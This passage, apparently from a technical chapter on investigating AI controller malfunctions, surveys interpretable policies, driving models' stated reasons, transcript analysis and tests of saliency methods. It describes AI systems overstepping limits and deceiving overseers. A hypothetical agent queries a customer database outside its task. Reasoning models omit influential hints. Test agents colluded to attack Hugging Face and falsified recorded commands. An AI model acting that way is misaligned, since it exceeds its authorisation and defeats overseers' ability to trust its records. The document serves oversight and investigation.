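Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws states from the records with a probability proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

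where V(s) is the total reward expected if the network chooses every action from state s onwards. This is close to the HIGHLIGHTS-style gap between the best and worst actions. If it is 2 at a crossing and 0.1 in an empty aisle, the program is 20 times as likely to draw the crossing. The tree therefore learns to copy the network most accurately where a wrong action would be costly.

Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a constructed problem in which a policy that disagrees with the expert in a single state earns nothing, while another that disagrees in almost every state earns nearly the full reward. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that got a perfect score, while a method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

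VIPER's weights, like the HIGHLIGHTS-style score, depend on the network's own estimates, so VIPER would probably have given a low weight to the last point at which the original warehouse vehicle could brake safely.

A tree is also easier to verify than a network, because it divides the possible inputs into regions with a simple rule for each. Bastani and colleagues used this to check a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, in which a single paddle keeps a ball in play. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test runs, but a program that searches for exceptions to logical formulas found that the paddle could oscillate and miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen. The researchers found the region where the tree chose a bad action and added one node at the top to correct it. The program then proved that the corrected tree would never lose, given the game's exact physics and a minimum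 ball speed. The repair was similar to that of the braking tree, except that a program found the failure and a person had to interpret it.

### The controller or a copy of it

The network that VIPER copied did not fail in that starting position, so the extra node is a repair only if the tree controls the paddle. If the tree is only used to explain the network, the node corrects a fault that the network doesn't have.

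A copy can also lack the original's faults. In one of Ringer and Tokic's tests, a network for landing a simulated spacecraft averaged 149 points, while the tree copied from it averaged 233. The tree must have done better in many landings where the network did badly, so it would be a poor guide to why those landings went wrong. Saulières counts 54 works on policies that are readable by design and 34 on readable copies of opaque ones. VIPER is in the second group, although its designers meant the tree to be used as the controller.

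A copy that agrees with its network on nearly every decision may still disagree with it during a malfunction. Suppose the warehouse network makes 20 decisions a second and a tree agrees with 99.9% of them. Over a four-minute drive, they would disagree roughly five times. The vehicle passed from the last safe braking point to its actual braking point in 0.15 seconds, or three decisions, so all three could be among the disagreements. They are also more likely to disagree there than in an ordinary aisle, because neither the network nor the tree had learned from a 900 kg load. Before using the tree as an explanation, an investigator should at least run it on the recorded inputs from those moments and compare its actions with the network's.

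### Policies written as programs

The braking tree can only approximate the relation between load, speed and stopping distance, and a closer approximation would need more branches. A short program can state it exactly:

brake if distance < (400 + load) × speed² / 2,000 + 0.2.

This covers every load and speed, with a margin of 20 centimetres. An engineer can recognise the empty vehicle's 400 kg and check the rest against the brakes' rated force.

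Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, learn policies of this kind. The designers define a small programming language for the task, which limits what a policy can contain. They train a network as a guide, then repeatedly make small changes to a program and keep those that bring its behaviour closer to the network's. In a car-racing simulator, the resulting programs drove more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to environments not encountered in training.

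Better transfer would matter a great deal for a system that operates outside its training coverage, but it may not come from writing the policy as a program. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles (2025) re-examined four papers that reported better generalisation from programs than from neural networks. They found that networks could generalise as well after simple changes to their training, such as using a simpler network with the same few inputs as the program, or a reward that allowed cautious driving.

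Newer methods use language models to write and revise the programs. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares three ways of doing this on a spacecraft landing task, and *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) produces programs with reasons in ordinary language. An investigator still has to check those reasons against the code after a malfunction, because only the code controls the system.

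A short program can also be hard to read. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints one for a car that must rock back and forth to escape a valley. The program calculates a weighted sum of position and speed for each of three actions, then takes the action with the highest sum. All nine numbers are visible, but most readers would have to try several examples to discover that the car usually pushes in the direction it is already moving.

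### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a stage where a model must express its input as named quantities before it makes a decision. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to build game-playing agents called SCoBots. A detector first turns the image into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Functions chosen by people then calculate relations between the objects, such as distance. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities alone, and VIPER converts the network into a decision tree that plays the game. In a skiing game, an investigator can see that the agent turned right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

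In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one moment of a game and saw that its choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. They then looked at how the opponent moved. The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle had a correlation of over 99%. The image of the ball also flickers, which may have made the paddle a more reliable signal.

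The researchers tested this by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The tree-based agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary networks trained on the same game. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness, since they marked both paddles and the ball, as one might expect for a good player.

To correct the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with some other properties and redundant actions, and trained the agent again. These changes did not lower its average score in the normal game, which was 17.2 before and 17.5 after on a scale from −21 to 21. An ordinary network averaged 16.4. The new agent could also play against an invisible opponent.

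This is good evidence that a readable policy can help people find a cause, because the researchers learned from the tree which object to hide. However, they weren't investigating a known failure, and nobody gave the same task to a group without the tree. Testing can also expose such faults. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) modified many Atari games and found that networks' scores often collapsed on versions simpler than the originals. Engineers could have found the Pong problem this way if they had thought to hide the opponent.

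Editing the concepts by hand is also risky. In a boxing game, the researchers removed properties they considered unimportant, and the average score fell from 97 to 69.

### Perception underneath a readable policy

A readable policy does not explain the detector that supplies its inputs. Delfosse and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the objects from the game's memory. In a separate test, they used similar agents with networks instead of trees, hid each object 5% of the time and added position errors of about 3 pixels. The agents still learned about as well in all games but one. Those errors were random, whereas a real detector may fail repeatedly on the same kind of object.

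In the Tempe crash, a readable planner would have made it easy to find the rule that discarded the pedestrian's history, but it wouldn't have shown why the detector kept changing her label. An investigator would need the detector's training data, further tests or a post-hoc explanation to learn that.

Rudin believes that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. For driving and robotics, the named concepts may not include everything the policy needs. The SCoBots had no concept for the walls of a maze, for example, and Delfosse and colleagues leave that to future work.

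### Performance and size

Kohler and colleagues tested how much performance controllers lose when they are made readable. They copied trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, weighted sums and very small networks. On simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched the originals. On simulated robots and Atari games, they performed worse on average. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in this version, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

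Ringer and Tokic allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that specify an action. Their results show a similar pattern.

| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | −101 | −102 |
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

They suggest that the limit on leaves probably caused the gap for the last two robots. VIPER's result for the running robot supports this, since its tree had 9,757 nodes and scored nearly as well as its network, with 4,014 points to 4,189. The walking robot's tree was also less consistent than its network, with a standard deviation of 1,061 points compared with 401. Kohler and colleagues count the running robot as solved at 3,000 points, so a policy can reach that threshold and still score far below a network.

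An investigator may not have to read the whole tree to follow one decision. If a tree with 1,024 leaves is evenly balanced, each decision takes ten comparisons, which she can check against the log. Kohler and colleagues therefore measure the effort of following one decision separately from the effort of reading the entire policy, using computing time and file size as stand-ins for human effort. The effort of reading the entire policy matters when she wants to change something, because a threshold near the top of the tree affects hundreds of other paths. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't trace the calculations in a deep VIPER tree by hand, even though a program can always list the rules behind a decision.

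Pruning a decision tree makes it easier to read, but the effect on performance is hard to predict. One of Ringer and Tokic's trees for landing a spacecraft averaged 237 points with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32. Scores varied so much between landings that chance may partly explain why the 32-leaf version did better than the 116-leaf one.

Another option is to train the tree directly instead of copying a network, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does with a method called SYMPOL. Its trees averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning and did better than those from other tree-learning methods on several control tasks. The paper warns that trees may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships, which would include stopping a loaded vehicle.

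Industrial plants may be an easier setting, because their sensors already measure named quantities such as pressure, temperature and flow. In *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes using Symbolic Machine Learning*, Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) simulated a plant that makes ethylene oxide, a flammable gas, and introduced faults such as low pressure at the source. Compact learned rules predicted the failures better than a neural network. The rules classify failures but don't control the plant, so the result supports Rudin's view of prediction from meaningful data more than it supports readable controllers.

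## Controllers that state their reasons in words

Some newer controllers are large, opaque networks that write down a reason before they act. This text isn't a post-hoc explanation, but engineers can't follow it as a decision rule either, as they can with a decision tree for braking. After a malfunction, an investigator may read this text first, so she needs to know whether the action depended on it.

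### A sentence before each manoeuvre

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model from the chip company NVIDIA that writes one sentence and then plans a path. The sentence, called a chain of causation, gives a manoeuvre and its cause, such as moving left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane. One network takes in the camera images and writes the sentence. A second network then generates the path by refining random numbers in steps. The signals it receives from the first network depend on both the images and the sentence, so it could rely on either.

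People and a labelling program supplied the reasons in the training data, so the model learned to write what an annotator would say about a scene. This makes its sentences plausible but doesn't ensure that they describe how it chose its path.

The successor, Alpamayo-1.5 (2026), has the same design. According to Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, the newer model also went through reinforcement learning, while R1 learned only from examples. (The R1 paper credits staff with work on reinforcement learning, so the downloadable version may differ from the one in the paper.)

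Other driving models connect words and actions differently. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and its path as one sequence of symbols. ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a numerical summary instead of the text. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes designs that produce both the text and the path from the same image features. The path doesn't depend on the text in these designs, partly because generating text is too slow for real-time driving. An investigator can therefore rule out the text as a cause of a malfunction from the design alone.

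### Changing the sentence to see whether the path moves

Manalu and colleagues edited the text of four driving models while keeping the camera images the same, then measured how far the planned path moved on average. In one edit, another language model rewrote the decision, for example from moving left to moving right. Because a network may react to any change in wording, the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

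effect of an edit = movement after the edit − movement after the paraphrase.

For comparison, they also blanked out the camera images. ORION's results come from a different set of driving scenes than the others.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
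| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning, and rewriting the decision moved its path about 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues call this a weak connection, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres more than the paraphrase did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

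Other tests of Alpamayo-1.5 contradict each other. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene and found that they had no measurable influence on the model's path, which stayed nearly identical. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites VLADriveBench, a driving-simulator test that found the model's reasoning did shape its actions. Differences in the scenes and in how the researchers inserted the text may explain the disagreement. An investigator would do better to edit the model's stated reason from her own incident and rerun that scene than to rely on general test results.

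A controller's text can influence its path and still describe it inaccurately. Alpamayo-1.5's text indicated a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, and its path ended on that side in 71 of them. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. The comparison uses the side on which the path ended, so text that correctly described a slight move left within the lane on a right-hand bend would apparently count as a mismatch. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could produce both the text and the matching path, so its text may often accurately describe a decision it did little to cause.

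Manalu and colleagues also removed objects that the models had given as reasons from the images. In 425 such cases across three models, the new text never treated the missing object as still present. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original text described moving right around a truck. With the truck removed, the new text described moving left because of another vehicle, but the path hardly changed. The text seems to be a better guide to what the model detected than to why it chose its path.

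Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects the decision process. In a human evaluation of a driving model, they found no consistent link between the quality of its reasoning and improvements in its path. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes comparing the reasoning with the path during the drive and raising an alarm if they don't match. It also describes a robot system that simulates several possible movements and carries out the one whose result best matches its written plan. These checks would make a log easier to interpret, but they would not rule out errors, because the stated reasoning can match the action when both are wrong.

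### Working back through an agent's transcript

A language-model agent leaves a longer record. Its transcript contains the instructions and tool calls, as well as the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and any messages from other agents.

Suppose the agent that strayed from its code repository into the customer database had been told to get a failing billing test to pass, "whatever it takes". At step 16, it used the password to query the database. The investigator first writes down the authorised scope and compares each tool call with it. Step 16 is the first call outside that scope. She then checks the earlier steps for anything that could have prompted the query. At step 15, the agent wrote that it needed real billing totals. At step 14, it had opened a setup file that contained the password and a comment recommending the live database.

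To test these links, she restores the files and the conversation to an earlier point, changes one item and lets the agent continue with a copy of the database. The model's output is partly random, so she runs each version 20 times. The results might look like this.

| Change | Runs that query the database |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 20 |
| Comment deleted from the setup file, password left in | 4 of 20 |
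| "Whatever it takes" deleted from the instruction | 16 of 20 |
| Reasoning at step 15 replaced with a plan to use sample data | 15 of 20 |

The comment made the query much more likely. The reason the agent wrote at step 15 seems to have had little effect of its own, although the agent may also have reread the comment and returned to its old plan.

The answer depends on the starting point. If the investigator changes the instruction but keeps steps 2 to 14, she tests only the instruction's direct effect on later steps. With a different instruction from the start, the agent might never have opened the setup file.

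### Finding the decisive step automatically

When several agents work together, a transcript can be too long for a person to read closely, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the error that caused a failure. In 2025, a team from Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions published Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains 184 failed runs, each annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes that step as the earliest critical error that made the system fail. In the original tests, language models that read the logs identified the agent with at best 53.5% accuracy and the exact step with at best 14.2%. Naming the agent is easier because an answer can pick the wrong step and still get the agent right, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic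 Systems* (2026) points out.

Results have improved since, mainly in finding the step at fault. In *DeFA* (2026), three language models that went through the logs step by step found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs and the agent at fault in 41% to 47%. They came within three steps of the right one in about 60% of runs, which would at least give an investigator a place to start reading. *AgenTracer* trains a small model for this task on failures produced by replaying runs with changes and by inserting faults. The model outperformed much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18%.

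The annotators' labels are uncertain because a person judged the cause after the event. *Who&When Pro* avoids this by replaying a successful run up to a certain step and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the 12,326 runs in which the error turned success into failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because attribution there is "nearly saturated". However, one inserted error in an otherwise successful run may be much easier to spot than a natural failure caused by several small mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues for accepting more than one responsible step.

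The benchmarks also define their target differently. *CoEvo-RSI* defines the decisive step as the one where the failure can no longer be reversed, which may come well after the earliest error. All of the benchmarks start from a task that the agents failed. The agent that queried the customer database may have repaired the billing test perfectly, so someone looking for the cause of a wrong answer would never examine its run.

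### Reasons that the transcript leaves out

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested language models on questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models' reasoning usually looked complete even though it left out the hint that had determined the answer.

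*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models and compared their reasoning with their final answers. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the model, 55.4% of the responses acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning, and another 11.8% didn't acknowledge it at all. An investigator with only the final answers would therefore miss most of these influences. The higher rate of acknowledgement doesn't prove that models have become more faithful since 2025, because the models and hints were different, and a model can mention a hint without indicating that the hint decided its answer.

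OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model, is less monitorable.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour, and the researchers published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

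In a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, each agent's authorised task was to attack one practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had therefore gone beyond their authorised task by 8 July, when they started to communicate, three days before the main attack. OpenAI traces the agents' habit of communicating back to May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it.

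The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

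The agents had also falsified a recorded command or its output in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments with such tampering, but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The first accounts, including a July report in Fortune (2026), had suggested that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When limited to one main reason per agent, it assigned about 60% to the scorer and 30% to solutions.

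The transcripts also show that the agents had a faulty process model. They had already worked out how to produce the codes that the test required, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code they hadn't obtained through the specified weakness. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Many agents also had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness could not give access to the code. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its programs.

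Investigators could hardly have learned from sensor data and commands alone that the agents expected a check that didn't exist. The obvious test of whether this expectation motivated the attack is to rerun the agents with correct information about the scorer and see whether they still attack Hugging Face. The investigators could not do this for most of the agents, because about 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented a test that could have refuted the explanation of the agents' motive.

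There is some reason to take the written reasoning seriously. The agents worked hard to falsify their recorded commands but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to see it. Many wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents may still have left out some influences, as the models in the hint tests did.

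Wijk and colleagues are less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. They spent six days at OpenAI and didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail. Most transcripts were too long to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had run the other 5% of the agents, to analyse them. It made several errors that they caught late, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. They found little sign that the agents had tried to deceive people, but they say they might have missed such attempts and can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could cover, and their remit didn't include how the behaviour arose in training.

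On 27 June, before the attack, an ordinary security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity without relying on the agents' reasoning. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

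## Testing an explanation before acting on it

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not rerun most of the agents, so their account of the agents' motive went untested. After most malfunctions the controller still exists, so an investigator can try to refute an explanation before starting a repair. She can test the method that produced the explanation or the explanation itself.

### Scrambling the weights

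If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this to test saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. After each step they compared the new saliency map with the original.

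Plain gradients passed the test, and so did GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, which works backwards through the network and discards negative values on the way, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled.

With integrated gradients, the method that Hilton and colleagues used on CoinRun, the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original ones almost as soon as the scrambling began, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the scores after several more steps. Such methods roughly multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is always 0, and a white digit on a black background therefore keeps its shape even when the gradients are random.

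Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network and no training data, and its output looked strikingly like the maps that failed. A forklift has strong edges, so its outline could appear on such a map just because it is in the photograph, and a technician might mistake that outline for evidence that the policy had detected the forklift.

A second version of the test scrambles the training labels. The researchers trained networks on randomly relabelled images until they had memorised over 95% of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. Engineers could do the same for a vehicle by shuffling the steering commands paired with the recorded scenes, but they would need the training data and another round of training.

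Failing the test isn't always conclusive, because the outcome depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation marked that object, and its maps of the trained network differed clearly from those of a random network. In a picture with a single object, a map has little else to mark, so an investigator should run the test on scenes with several objects.

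The weight test can rule out a method that ignores the network, but it can't show that the remaining methods are right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on its own image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after the weights changed, and took this as a sign that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". But random noise generated from the weights would also change completely when the weights changed.

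### Changing the object on the map

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour, and only three came with a further experiment. Some of the claims were untestable. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would refute the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

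One recommendation is to write each claim in a fixed form: a certain object is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. An experimenter can then change the object and check whether the agent behaves as the claim predicts. She should change it in the game or simulator instead of covering part of the image, so that the network receives a scene that could occur.

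In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Atrey and colleagues tested the well-known claim that trained agents learn to aim at a "tunnel" through the wall of bricks, which saliency maps appear to support by lighting up around the tunnel. They moved the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent had learned to look for tunnels, the bright area should have moved too. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right, and moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original saliency pattern. This counts against a general tunnel-seeking rule, although the researchers measured the saliency map and not where the agent sent the ball.

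Researchers measured an agent's behaviour in Amidar, a maze game in which the agent must avoid enemies. In the saliency maps, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the agent's own figure. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent collected different amounts of reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed, so nobody could have used the maps to tell which changes would do harm.

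An investigator can remove the highlighted object from her recorded scene and rerun the controller, as Manalu and colleagues did with driving models. She should also rerun it after altering an object of similar size that the map left dark. If the vehicle's braking changes in both cases, the map has not distinguished the highlighted object from the other one.

### Planting a fault

An explanation method that can't find a fault planted by engineers deserves little trust with an unknown one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers. They compared the explanation maps by visual similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0.

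| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| All birds photographed against sky and all dogs against bamboo | The maps marked the background, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 to the expected map |
| 10% of training labels swapped | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as with the right label (0.73 to 0.99) |
| Weights accidentally reset | Guided backpropagation and several related methods missed resets in the layers nearest the output |
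| Inputs from outside the training coverage | Maps often looked normal |

The expected map in the top row was lenient. Against a stricter version, which put all the importance on the background and none on the animal, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1.

The bottom row is relevant to boundary violations. The researchers gave a picture of clothing to a network trained only on handwritten digits and compared its map with that of a network trained on clothing. For plain gradients, the maps had a visual similarity of 0.70, but their rankings of pixels by importance were almost uncorrelated. A program that compared rankings could have detected the difference, while a person looking at the map would probably have seen an ordinary picture of a shirt.

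The background fault was a favourable case because the researchers knew what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined cases where the user doesn't know what to look for. The researchers trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a false cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched its answer to the class linked to it more than 85% of the time, and as healthy if it did so less than 10% of the time.

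Attribution maps could reveal that a network relied on a cue when the user knew about the cue and could see it in the image. The maps did worse when the cue was a blurred background. On ordinary images without the cue, none of the tested methods could conclusively distinguish a faulty network from a healthy one. Maps could also highlight a tag in the image when the network did not use it.

An investigator has one advantage over these users, because her recording may well contain the cue. But false alarms can still mislead her. If the map marks a hospital tag or a patch of glare, she needs to know whether a healthy network's map would mark it too.

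Both studies also tested people. In the 2020 study, 54 participants rated whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a healthy network, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 1 for one with swapped labels. Participants rejected faulty networks mainly because they could see wrong answers. When the network relied on backgrounds, most noticed that the map marked something unexpected, yet some still recommended the network. In the 2022 study, which had 200 participants, no explanation helped people who had not been told about the possible cues. Among those who had been told, only one method helped, and only when the cues were visible. That method scores how strongly the network's answer depends on a concept that the user supplies.

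*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results on artificial faults might not hold for real ones. The most recent tests plant hidden behaviour in language models, and Rachum and colleagues report two from 2026. In AuditBench, tools that did well on their own often failed to help an AI agent investigate. In Pando, most methods that used a model's internals did no better than methods that only questioned the model, given the same budget.

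The warehouse's engineers could run their own version of this test by training one copy of the policy on loads up to 400 kg and another on loads up to 1,000 kg. They would then apply the explanation method to both copies when both brake under a 900 kg load. Shapley values with a reference load of 300 kg would probably attribute part of the braking to the load in both copies. A method can't diagnose this fault if it produces the same explanation for the faulty copy and the healthy one.

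### Why methods disagree

An investigator who runs several explanation methods will often get conflicting answers. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

Agreement between explanations is also weak evidence that they are right. In networks built from simple on-off units without offsets, DeepLift and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation give the same result as multiplying the input by its gradient, so matching maps from all three methods would count as only one piece of evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement a goal of training, so that engineers can adjust how far a network's explanations differ. Agreement produced this way is little evidence that the explanations are right.

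Methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose two controllers compute a brake command from the vehicle's speed x, in suitable units. One uses f(x) = x and the other uses g(x) = 3x − 2x². The recorded speed is 1 and the baseline speed is 0.

| | f(x) = x | g(x) = 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to speed | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at 1 | 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
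| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.88 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the whole change in output among the inputs. Speed is the only input, so it gets a score of 1 for both f and g. But a slightly faster vehicle brakes harder under f and more gently under g, so the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g. The two kinds of method therefore correctly give opposite signs for g.

### The impossibility theorems

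Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The method must be complete, meaning that its scores add up to

f(x) − the average of f over the baseline.

The explanation must also be linear. If the model's output is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input's score must equal the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

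The theorem also assumes that the input of interest can vary continuously around its recorded value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the investigator is asking about. The family of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the recorded value and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

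Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the recorded value and any score, some model in the family has both. The proof keeps the function fixed near the recorded value and changes it farther away until it has the required score. A rising function and a falling one can therefore have the same score. Suppose an investigator uses the score to decide whether braking rises or falls with speed, and her rule correctly classifies every falling function at least 70% of the time. The rule will then also classify some rising function as falling at least 70% of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the score and answering "falling" at random 70% of the time.

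A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect. A large score doesn't guarantee that small changes in the input matter, either. In the warehouse, the load had a large Shapley value even though small changes in it didn't matter.

Ordinary training might avoid the troublesome functions, so the scores could still be useful for a particular network despite the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell the direction of an input's effect, or whether the effect was large. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close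 to chance on images. The image result may be less relevant in practice, because the researchers scored individual pixels and investigators usually look at whole regions.

Attribution still works for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even on some very simple functions when inputs are correlated, but it also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of inputs. For a vehicle, this might mean scoring load and motor current as a group, because the current rises with the load.

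The most dependable route is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in one input. The investigator tries n random values within a range δ and wants to detect any effect of at least ε. In the worst case, she succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give her a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when inputs act together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. The warehouse network makes 20 decisions a second, so that would still take only about 17 minutes.

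### One accident and several accounts

An incident adds a difficulty that the tests on image classifiers don't have. There is one event, everyone knows how it ended, and people devise the explanations afterwards to fit it. Three engineers might explain the warehouse collision in three ways: glare hid the forklift, the policy makes no allowance for loads over 600 kg, or the policy detects forklifts late because training included few of them. Each account implies that the vehicle would brake too late in the recorded scene, so the recording can't favour one over another. In terms of odds,

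new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under account A ÷ chance of the evidence under account B).

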